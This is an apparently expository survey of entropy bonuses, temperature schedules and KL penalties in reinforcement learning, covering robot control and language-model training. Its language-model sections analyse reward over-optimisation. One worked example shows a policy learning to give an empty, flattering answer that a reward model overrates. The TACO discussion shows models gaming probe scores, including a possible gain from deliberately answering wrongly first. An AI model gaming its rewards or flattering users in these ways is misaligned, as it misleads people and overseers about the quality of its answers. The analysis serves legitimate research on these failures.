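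| Temperature | Chance of ever going narrow again |
|---|---|
| 1/(n+1) | 1% |
| 1/√(n+1) | 98% |
| 0.5/ln(n+1) | 100% |
| 0.2 throughout | 100% |

The fast schedule, which did much better with exact gradients, almost always leaves this agent on the wrong route permanently. Even with the second schedule, the agent takes only about four more narrow trips on average if they all give a reward of 0, and then stops taking that route. With the third schedule, the chance of a narrow trip falls only as 1/(n+2). These chances add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to try the narrow route again, however many times in a row it has received 0.

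*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) proves a general version of this for bandits, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. ("Boltzmann exploration" is another name for choosing by the softmax formula.) Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the temperature in round t is always below 1/(2 ln t), regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds on at least one task with two options. The proof uses an unlucky start like the one above. If the chances of returning to the better option add up to less than 1, the agent may never return to it.

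Cooling too slowly also increases regret, because the agent keeps choosing the worse option after it has learned which is better. To keep regret near the best achievable level, 1/τ has to grow about as fast as ln(Δ²t)/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two options. For Δ = 0.1 and large t, that is roughly 10 ln t, five times the level at which an agent can get stuck on some other task. A designer who does not know Δ therefore cannot pick a single steadily falling temperature schedule that works well on every task.

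*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) repairs this by inserting periods of pure exploration between periods of softmax choice. The exploration periods become longer over time but can take up an arbitrarily small share of training. With K options and T rounds, the regret is at most of order K(ln T)^(1+α), for any positive α the designer chooses. The temperature no longer has to provide all the exploration, so it can fall without leaving the agent stuck.

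The cooling schedule can also depend on the agent's experience. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) proposes lowering the temperature slowly while the agent's rewards vary a lot, and faster once its return has stabilised. The central path suggests why. In the two-route task, the true return of the KL-penalised policy rises with 1/τ at a rate equal to the variance of the return, 0.25p(1 − p). This variance is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0025 at p = 0.99. A small change in 1/τ therefore alters the agent's performance most when its returns vary most, which is when a learner needs the most time to adjust. However, returns can also vary because the task itself is random, and then their variance is a less reliable sign of whether the policy is ready for a lower temperature.

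## Fixed and adaptive temperatures in control experiments

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a critic, which estimates the soft Q-value of each action from a buffer of past transitions, and an actor, which is the policy. Training moves the actor towards the softmax of the critic's estimates. For a continuous action, such as the torque on a joint, the actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. SAC then samples from this distribution and squashes the sample into the allowed range.

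In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) kept the temperature at 1 and multiplied the task rewards by a constant, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by that constant. The constant was 5 for four simulated robots with one, two or four legs, and 10 or 20 for two humanoids, so the effective temperatures ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. When they varied the constant for the four-legged robot, a small value left the policy nearly uniform. With a large value, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and stayed poor. The constant was the only setting they had to tune for each task.

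### Holding entropy at a target

The right temperature also changes during training, because an agent collects larger rewards as it improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore let the algorithm set it. The designer chooses a target entropy H̄, and the agent solves a constrained problem:

maximise the expected sum of task rewards, subject to E[H(π(·|s_t))] ≥ H̄ at every step t.

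The average covers the states the agent may be in at that step, so the agent can act precisely in some states and randomly in others.

The temperature τ is the Lagrange multiplier of this problem. For a given τ, the agent maximises return plus τ(H − H̄) per step, where H is the policy's entropy and H̄ is the target. Meanwhile, the algorithm changes τ in small steps that reduce the average of τ(H − H̄), so τ rises when the entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

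Suppose an agent chooses once between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the target entropy is 0.33, that of a 90/10 choice. The temperature settles at τ = 0.5/ln 9 = 0.23, where the softmax policy has this entropy, and the agent loses an average of 0.05 per choice however long it trains. With rewards ten times as large, the temperature would settle at 2.3 and the agent would still choose 90/10. Tuning the temperature makes the policy independent of the reward scale but does not remove the regularisation error.

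Tuned SAC looks for the best policy whose entropy is at least the target. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the entropy to end up at the target, since the best policy without this constraint is deterministic. The temperature usually starts at 1 and falls a long way, as it would in annealing, but it stops falling once the entropy reaches the target.

The standard entropy target is −1 for each number the agent controls. If each number lies between −1 and 1, this corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09. For the reward −a² in the earlier example, the temperature would settle at 0.016 and the agent would lose 0.008 in reward per step.

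Tuned temperatures are still common. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) uses one for two-armed space robots, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses one for an underwater robot that follows pipelines. The underwater robot's temperature cannot fall below 0.018, so some entropy bonus remains even if the policy's entropy stays above its target of −1.8. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining the entropy of a whole trajectory instead of each step.

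### Lowering the target

The temperature can still fall towards zero if the policy's entropy never gets down to the target. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) report this for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*. When they set the target to 1% of the maximum entropy, or 0.022, the policy's entropy levelled off at about 0.1 and the temperature kept falling exponentially. They attribute the plateau to actions with almost the same effect. With a target of half the maximum, the policy's entropy reached it and the temperature showed no long-term decline.

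Such a collapse is a risky form of annealing because it can happen early in training. The actor then fits a nearly deterministic policy to a critic that has learned little, and its probabilities become so extreme that later training can hardly change them. A high fixed entropy target keeps the policy too random instead. Earlier advice was to set the target at 98% of the maximum entropy, but with two actions, a policy at that target chooses the better one only 58% of the time.

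Xu and colleagues start the target entropy at its maximum, ln|A|, and track the running mean and standard deviation of the policy's entropy. They multiply the target by a fixed factor below 1 whenever the mean is close to the target and the standard deviation is small, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

This schedule did best in 8 of 24 environments, mostly Atari games, in a comparison with fixed targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum. Each fixed target did best in fewer environments, but the comparison used only three runs per environment. In Ms. Pac-Man, the schedule also clearly beat one that lowered the target at preset times.

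The same schedule worked badly for soft Q-learning, which computes its policy directly from the Q-values. Lowering the target shifts the whole policy at once, and its score in the game Seaquest dropped to zero. SAC's actor is a separate network that adjusts gradually to a new temperature, so the critic has a steadier policy to evaluate.

With continuous actions, an entropy target of zero would still leave the policy quite random. The entropy of a normal distribution goes to minus infinity as its spread shrinks, so reaching the exact optimum would require lowering the target without limit.

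### Removing the randomness after training

In their tests, Haarnoja and colleagues replaced SAC's random actions with the mean of the policy's distribution, which generally raised the four-legged robot's return. For the reward −a², taking the mean removes the entire loss of reward, because the distribution is centred on the best action.

The mean is a worse choice when errors in one direction reduce the reward more than errors in the other. Suppose an action a between −1 and 1 has a reward of 1 − a if a ≥ 0, and −20 otherwise. The best action is 0. At τ = 0.1, the soft-optimal policy spreads over the nonnegative actions with a mean of 0.1, so the mean action earns 0.9 instead of 1. *Soft Actor-Critic* notes that the mean is not, in general, the action with the highest return.

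Using the mean also does not remove a learned preference for states with more room for random behaviour. In the two-route task at τ = 1, for example, the most likely action is still to take the wide route.

### Entropy in the current state and in future values

That preference arises only when the values of future states include entropy bonuses. Yu and colleagues tested whether including them is necessary, using the two modified versions of SAC described earlier. SACLite leaves entropy out of future values, and SACZero subtracts the running average of the bonus.

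Some of SAC's problems, as in the chain and walking tasks, came from episodes that could end early. The derivation of the tuned temperature assumes that every episode has a fixed number of steps, so it can drop the constant −τH̄ from each step. Keeping that constant would make the average bonus zero once the entropy reached the target, which is close to what SACZero does.

But SAC also did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks that never end, pushing a box and picking one up. Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The bonus shifts as the temperature adapts, so the values the critic has to learn keep changing. The bonus may also draw the agent towards behaviour that does not help the task.

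SACZero removes most of the first problem but not the second. It matched SACLite at pushing, which suggests that the moving values were the problem there. At picking up the box, it came between SAC and SACLite, so both problems probably mattered. On eight further tasks without early endings, SACLite was much better than SAC on three and about equal on the rest, while SACZero did not improve on SAC, so the bonus itself seems to have been the problem in those tasks.

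Starting the temperature at 0.1 instead of 1 helped SAC on some tasks, but on others it took away exploration that the agent needed. Yu and colleagues warn that the bonus can have harmful effects that last after it has faded. By then the agent may have settled on a poor policy, and it no longer explores enough to leave it.

### A toy task in which entropy reverses the choice

In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues examine how entropy bonuses in future values can mislead SAC. In their small task, described earlier, the good state gives a reward of 1 for the middle tenth of the actions and −20 for the rest, while the bad state always gives −1. At τ = 1, the agent prefers the bad state because its soft value is about −0.3, while the good state's is about −0.6.

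If we ignore the discount and the negligible −20 term, the good state at another temperature τ is worth 1 + τ ln 0.2 and the bad state is worth −1 + τ ln 2. The two values are equal at τ = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87, and the agent prefers the good state below that temperature. At τ = 0.5, for example, the values are 0.20 and −0.65.

SAC needs a lower temperature than this because its actor uses a bell-shaped distribution, which cannot cover the middle tenth evenly without sometimes choosing actions in the −20 region. Zhang and colleagues report a wider gap for the distributions SAC learned at τ = 1, with values of −1.70 and −0.49. Even with the best possible bell-shaped distribution, the preference reverses only when the temperature falls to about 0.73.

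No temperature is low enough for every version of the task. If the bad state gave 0.8 instead of −1, the agent would still prefer it at τ = 0.1, though it would lose less reward by doing so. When the good state's action range is a tenth as wide as the bad state's, the agent prefers the bad state only if its reward is within τ ln 10 of the good state's, so it loses at most 2.3τ in reward.

### The general construction and the limits on entropy

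In the added states of the general theorem, let w₁ be the width of the range of actions that continues to the original next state, and w₂ the width of the range that ends the episode. If continuing is worth Q₁ and ending is worth Q₂, each range counts by its width in the soft value of the added state:

V = τ ln( w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ) ).

The extra step would delay later rewards, so the construction adds a reward for continuing, equal to (1 − γ) times the next state's value. The added state then has the same ordinary value as the original next state, provided that ending the episode is worse than continuing. The widths affect the soft value but not the ordinary value.

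Suppose τ = 1, one next state is worth 10 and another 0, and ending the episode is so bad that its term is negligible. If the range of actions leading to the better state is 0.0025 wide, the soft value of the state before it is 10 + ln 0.0025 ≈ 4. If the range leading to the worse state is 150 wide, the soft value of the state before that one is 0 + ln 150 ≈ 5. The agent therefore favours the path to the state worth 0. Repeating this in every state gives the worst-case result described earlier.

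This is consistent with the bound τ ln|A|/(1 − γ), which applies to finite sets of actions. Dividing the wide range into pieces of width 0.0025 would give 60,000 actions. An agent that always went that way could collect at most ln 60,000 ≈ 11 in entropy, so the bound would allow a loss of 11, which is more than the 10 the agent could lose. With continuous actions, the good range can be as narrow as needed, so the bound does not limit the loss.

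The construction also depends on the temperature. In the example, the agent prefers the better state again once τ is below 10/ln 60,000 = 0.91. For a loss of 10 at τ = 0.01, the two widths would have to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. A ratio of this size seems implausible for a single decision but can arise over many steps, because the fractions of acceptable actions multiply. If a quadrotor has to keep each of its four rotors within an interval covering a tenth of its range for 100 steps, only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ of the possible action sequences works.

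### SAC and PPO on six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five runs per task. SAC did worse than PPO on the three tasks with complex dynamics: driving a vehicle along a curved path at speed, flying a quadrotor along a line, and controlling a small quadruped robot. It did better at swinging up and balancing a two-link arm (Acrobot), getting round a wall (Obstacle2D) and hopping on one leg (Hopper). SAC could also fly a simplified quadrotor, controlling only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to control all four rotors.

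SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so these scores alone do not identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second critic without entropy on the same data, leaving SAC's training unchanged. In one state, the vehicle was about to leave the path. The soft Q-values were higher for an action that took it further off, while the plain Q-values were highest in a small region of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO did. SAC's data was therefore sufficient to identify the better action, but the entropy term obscured it in the soft Q-values.

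On the other three tasks, the same distortion helped. In Obstacle2D, moving towards the goal brings the agent against the wall. PPO's policy settled there and narrowed before it had found a way round either end, while SAC's soft Q-values drew the agent towards both ends of the wall. In one state during Hopper training, SAC leaned forward, a risky move with a lower plain Q-value than a steadier pose. Leaning forward led to higher rewards once the robot had learned what to do next.

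### Switching entropy off in some states

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both the soft and the plain critic and chooses between them in each state. It samples several actions from the current policy and computes the cosine similarity between their soft and plain Q-values. If the similarity is above a threshold, the actor learns from the soft values, and otherwise from the plain ones. When it uses the plain values, it keeps the entropy term for the current state, so its update is the same as SACLite's.

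The table gives average returns with standard deviations. Higher returns are better, so for the vehicle and the quadrotor the best results are closest to zero.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, tuned temperature | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

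SAC-AdaEnt clearly improved the quadrotor's return. It also improved the vehicle's return, but the runs varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. Tuning SAC's temperature helped the vehicle and hurt the quadrotor, and tuned SAC did not match PPO on either task. A tuned temperature is the same in every state, even though some states require more precision than others. Switching from SAC to SAC-AdaEnt made little difference in Obstacle2D, Acrobot and Hopper. The same adaptation also improved soft Q-learning on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

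Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values across all actions becomes unrealistic when an agent controls many things at once. Cosine similarity is also a poor test of whether two critics agree. For two actions, the Q-values (100, 101) and (101, 100) have a similarity of 0.99995, although they rank the actions in opposite order. The experiments also left out SACLite, so they do not show whether deciding state by state whether to include entropy in future values works better than always leaving it out.

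### Smoother optimisation

Randomness can also help an agent that has nothing left to explore. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, trained an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so the result did not depend on sampling. About 25% of the random starting points still led to the lesser reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus that faded during training.

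They explain this by the shape of the objective. A nearly deterministic policy that heads for the lesser reward lies in a flat region, where small parameter changes bring no improvement. Along the straight line from there to a good policy, the return first drops sharply. When they added entropy to the objective, many small changes became improvements. When they also made the policy more random, the drop along that line disappeared.

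This seems to conflict with the theorems in which training on exact gradients needs no entropy bonus, but those theorems mostly cover the natural policy gradient, which rescales its steps to suit probability distributions. Ahmed and colleagues used ordinary gradient ascent, and they note that natural gradients work well in flat regions.

In experiments on simulated robots, the standard deviation of the policy's actions was set directly, and performance was measured with the randomness switched off. In Hopper and a two-legged walker, policies trained with more randomness ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they tolerated larger learning steps. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, the final rewards were similar at all levels of randomness. These experiments support training with a random policy, but they do not show that entropy has to count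 towards future values.

### Robustness to changes in the task

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that return plus entropy equals the worst-case return over a certain set of altered reward functions. For example, with two actions and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy at τ = 1, an adversary sees the policy and may lower each action's reward by an amount x (or raise it, if x is negative), as long as the average of exp(x) over the two actions is at most 1. Against a 90/10 policy, the worst change lowers the first action's reward by 0.59 and raises the second's by 1.61. The agent loses 0.37 on average, which is its KL divergence from the uniform policy. The loss would be 0.69 for a deterministic policy and zero for the uniform policy.

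Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem concerns changed dynamics, such as a new obstacle, and has stronger conditions. The agent must train on a pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the task reward plus the entropy of the next state. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the task reward the agent earns under altered transitions. Training on the task reward itself does not guarantee this bound. The set of changes covered grows with the policy's entropy, so lowering the target entropy to get closer to the original optimum also shrinks that set. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the robustness appears only at fairly high temperatures. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, some reward has a soft-optimal policy that is best in the worst case, but finding that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

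In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and an obstacle was added only after training. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with one varied its route and often got past. An agent that switched to its mean action for the test would lose much of that variety.

An experiment on a physical robot provides less direct evidence. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot with SAC on flat ground for about two hours. It could then walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. They credit entropy for this, but they did not test a robot trained without it.

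Yu and colleagues compared SAC with SACLite in a simple navigation task where an L-shaped obstacle appeared after training. SAC had an average return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68, while the best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3. In this task, keeping the policy random during training was enough for robustness, without also rewarding the agent for reaching states where it could act randomly later.

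## Shaping, KL penalties and entropy bonuses in training language models

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each action simply appends its token to the state. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

The model usually receives a single reward, for the finished answer. The reward may come from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the result of a maths problem. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and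 divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective for training on human preferences. For a prompt x and complete answers y, the model maximises

Σ π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ],

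where r is the score from the reward model and the reference π_ref is the model as it was before this stage of training. The solution is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. As in the earlier proof for the softmax policy, the objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β), which is largest when π = π_β. The formula holds for whole answers, even though the model chooses one token at a time, because appending a token involves no chance and the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the answer.

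The coefficient β is a temperature. If one answer scores 1 more than another, its odds against the other are exp(1/β) times what they were in the reference model. That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reference model that is right 20% of the time becomes right 93% of the time at β = 0.25. The probability of each correct answer rises by the same factor, so the correct answers keep the same relative proportions. As β goes to zero, the policy becomes the reference model restricted to the highest-scoring answers, which is an optimal policy for the reward model.

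### Why designers may want to keep the penalty

Lowering the temperature to zero was desirable in the control tasks because the reward defined the task, but a reward model only approximates what people want. Chu lists over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits blind spots in the reward model, as a known problem with this kind of training.

Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer 70% of the time, a good one 29.9% of the time and an empty but flattering one 0.1% of the time. People would value these at 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

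| β | Probability of the flattering answer | Average reward-model score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Lowering β always raises the reward model's score, but below about 0.3 it makes the answers worse. Regularisation still keeps the policy from reaching the highest score the reward model could give, but here the designer wants this regularisation error. Annealing β to zero would remove it and produce a model that almost always flatters.

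A KL penalty discourages answers that are unusual under the reference model, whether they are good or bad, so it helps here only because the reference model rarely gives the flattering answer. If the reference model gave that answer 10% of the time and the good one 20% of the time, the trained model would flatter 93% of the time at β = 0.3.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, measured a proxy failing in this way. They trained a model to answer questions about images with the help of code that crops or enlarges them. Two probes, one before the model ran the code and one after, interrupted it and made it answer immediately. One version of the training added both probes' scores to the reward. Its accuracy during training rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below that of a model trained only on the correctness of its final answers. Feng and colleagues explain that the model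 could raise the probe scores by writing an answer early in its reasoning, which its answers to the probes would then copy. They used no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented the over-optimisation.

Designers who use RLVR often leave out the KL penalty because a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a reward model. But the program's check is still a proxy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out that a correct final answer does not guarantee valid steps.

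A very small β does little to limit the optimum. Chu uses 0.004, at which a difference of 0.05 in raw reward would multiply the odds by about 270,000. Such a model stays near its reference mostly because training stops early, which has much the same effect as a higher β.

### Entropy collapse

Models trained for reasoning tend to lose their randomness quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve

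R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance on held-out problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants for each fit. When entropy reaches zero the curve gives b − a, so it predicts a ceiling on performance.

Their explanation starts from the logits, the numbers that a model turns into probabilities with a softmax. If an update changes the logit of token v by Δz(v), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

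−Cov( ln π(v), Δz(v) ),

where the covariance uses the policy's own probabilities. The natural policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the token's advantage, so entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the better ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token is better by d and the step size is η, entropy falls by about 0.2ηd. If the unlikely token is better by d, entropy rises by the same amount. A pretrained model already tends to prefer good tokens, so most updates reduce its entropy. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the formula predicted the direction of the change between neighbouring checkpoints 95.5% of the time, leaving out one failed run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that a more severe collapse goes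 with worse calibration.

Learning can stop if the policy's entropy collapses. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Han Shen proves that the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy over a whole answer, so the gradient shrinks to zero as the entropy does. If a model always writes the same answer, right or wrong, training has no other answer to compare it with.

But successful learning also lowers entropy. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete answers into three parts: uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, variety among right answers, and variety among wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, with four equally likely correct solutions and a hundred equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 4.46. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.25 is right 93% of the time and has an entropy of only 1.85, although the four correct solutions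 are still equally likely. Entropy falls almost entirely because the model makes fewer mistakes.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six algorithms. The level of entropy did not predict accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of the smaller model's training, yet that model scored 61% on the MATH500 test. The larger model trained with GTPO scored 71%, compared with 77% for the best model of that size. In all twelve trained models, the average entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once with each algorithm, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

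Every model that could be assessed had also lost some variety among its correct solutions. The reward is the same for every correct answer, so maximizing it does not require this loss. A likely cause is that training reinforces only the correct solutions that happen to be sampled in a group.

### Entropy bonuses over a large vocabulary

The obvious remedy, a plain entropy bonus, has not worked well. Shen reports that Cui and colleagues changed the size of the bonus on some maths tasks and found no effect on accuracy.

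Shen's bound on the bias from the full bonus grows with the length of the answer and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a single correct answer of 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a weight of τ = 0.002, the bound allows a loss of 0.002 × 3,072 × ln 100,000 ≈ 71. The reward for a correct answer is only 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The full bonus adds about 0.023 for each token chosen uniformly at random, so a model really could earn more from 44 random tokens than from answering correctly.

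GRPO normally uses the one-step bonus, which does not directly reward the model for continuing to write. However, the bonus still raises the probabilities of unsuitable tokens wherever the choice of token has little effect on the reward.

Shen first tested this in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. A plain entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were. Computing the entropy over only the more likely actions helped even then. Shen's method, AEnt, uses this clamped bonus, leaving out the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and adjusting the bonus's weight during training.

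The next test used two models with 1.5 billion parameters, a base model and one already trained to reason. The table gives average scores over six maths benchmarks, calculated from Shen's results on each benchmark.

| Training | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

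The plain bonus added less than one point in each case, and AEnt added two to three. These scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, which probably makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are. The bonuses did save time, since the base model reached GRPO's best score after 49 GPU-hours with the plain bonus and 35 with AEnt, compared with 57 for GRPO alone.

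AEnt adjusts the weight of its entropy bonus much as SAC tunes its temperature. For the base model, it raised the weight when the clamped entropy fell below 0.15 and lowered it when the clamped entropy rose above 0.24. With a constant weight, entropy grew out of control partway through training and the model wrote longer answers with repetitive reasoning. The adaptive weight prevented this, but the two versions had similar accuracy. AEnt's higher scores therefore seem to come from restricting the vocabulary rather than adapting the weight.

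This differs from annealing because the weight could not fall below 0.0006, so the objective never returned to the task reward alone. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes an adaptive controller, arguing that a fixed weight cannot follow the changes in entropy during training. It objects to the exact bonus because computing it requires keeping the logits of the whole vocabulary in memory at every position.

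### Changing the updates instead of the reward

Because a small fraction of tokens accounts for most of the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues instead restrict the updates for those tokens. Their Clip-Cov method cuts off the extreme updates, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) sets this group at the top 0.02% of tokens in its own comparison.

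KL-Cov penalises divergence from the policy that produced the current batch of answers, not from a fixed reference. The penalty and its gradient are both zero until the policy moves, so it slows changes without pulling the model back to where it started. A model that always answered correctly would have zero advantages, so training with KL-Cov would leave it unchanged, whereas an entropy bonus would push it towards other tokens.

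verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for this method in a training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult school competition, the larger model gained about 15 points.

Later results are more mixed. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on the smaller models, but the larger model broke down. Its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew to the length limit. When every answer in a group fails, the rewards are identical and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus but describes a run in which Clip-Cov only slowed the collapse. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement.

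Clipping also affects entropy. PPO and GRPO clip updates by ignoring further changes to a token's probability once it has moved outside a set range. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, while clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. A designer can therefore counteract entropy collapse by adjusting the range's two limits, without changing the reward.

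### Potentials for the steps of an answer

A single reward at the end of an answer does not show which steps helped. Potential-based shaping looks like a natural way to give earlier feedback, and several 2026 papers use it or claim its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

GRPO can be used as a simple test of such claims. If the potential is zero at the end of every answer, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all the answers in a group. Subtracting the group's mean removes it. Such shaping therefore has no effect on GRPO unless the algorithm gives separate credit to each token or step. If an added term changes how GRPO ranks complete answers, it can't be potential-based shaping with zero terminal potential.

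Only the length value model of Zhang and colleagues satisfies the theorem as written. It predicts how much text remains as a value between −1 and 0, with values near 0 meaning that the end is close. Used as a potential, this value rewards tokens that bring the answer closer to its end. Zhang and colleagues set the potential to 0 at the end-of-text token and require the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the task.

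The discount factor could easily cause trouble, because the predictor needs a factor below 1 while language model training often uses no discounting. If the shaping term uses 0.999, the task uses 1 and the predictions are accurate, the terms that don't cancel add up to 0.37 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.14 for one of 2,000. The potential is meant to mark progress towards the end, but it would reward the model for writing more. Using Φ(s') − Φ(s) would fix this without retraining the predictor, since any function of the state can serve as a potential. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a model this way, so its effect on learning is unknown.

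TACO gives the model an extra reward for a single step, equal to the potential after using the tool minus the potential before. The potential is the score of a probe's answer, which is 1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none. Feng and colleagues cite the theorem, including the condition that the terminal potential is zero, but call their use of it a "soundness argument" and not a guarantee for the whole method.

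The caution is justified, because the method includes only one of the differences in the sum. Full shaping would also add the change in potential before the tool call and subtract the final potential when the answer ends. Without those terms, a model that is right from the start gets no extra reward, while one that is wrong before the tool call and right after it gets an extra 2. With TACO's weight of 0.15 on this part, and ignoring normalisation, the total rewards are 1 and 1.3, so a model could gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer first.

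Feng and colleagues prove that writing the final answer early gains nothing, because it raises both probe scores equally. The proof does not cover a deliberately wrong early answer, which lowers only the first score. The results show no sign that this did serious harm. The trained model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable model, and its answers became shorter during training. On five of the benchmarks, rewarding the difference between the two probe scores led to an average of 72.0%, against 67.5% for rewarding their sum.

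### Rewards for the quality of reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim invariance for a reward that depends on how well the model reasons. A separate network gives each piece of reasoning a quality score q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = v(0.8 + 0.2q),

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct answers therefore earn between 0.8 and 1. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies the same as for v alone.

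The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a question has two correct answers with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Both are optimal under v, but their new rewards are 0.98 and 0.9, so only the first is still optimal. The proof treats the quality score as a potential, but the sum of the differences still includes the finished answer's score because the potential is not zero at the end. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which is not a function of the text so far.

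If the model can choose any answer to each question separately, and each question has a correct answer, every optimal policy under the new reward always answers correctly. Some of the old optimal policies therefore remain optimal, and no other policies become optimal.

Without that freedom, accuracy can fall. Suppose a model can use one style of reasoning that is right 90% of the time and has a quality score of 0.2, or another that is right 85% of the time and has a score of 0.9. The average rewards are 0.76 and 0.83, so training favours the less accurate style. The loss of accuracy is limited, because a policy's average reward lies between 80% and 100% of its accuracy. The policy with the highest reward is therefore at least 80% as accurate as the most accurate one available.

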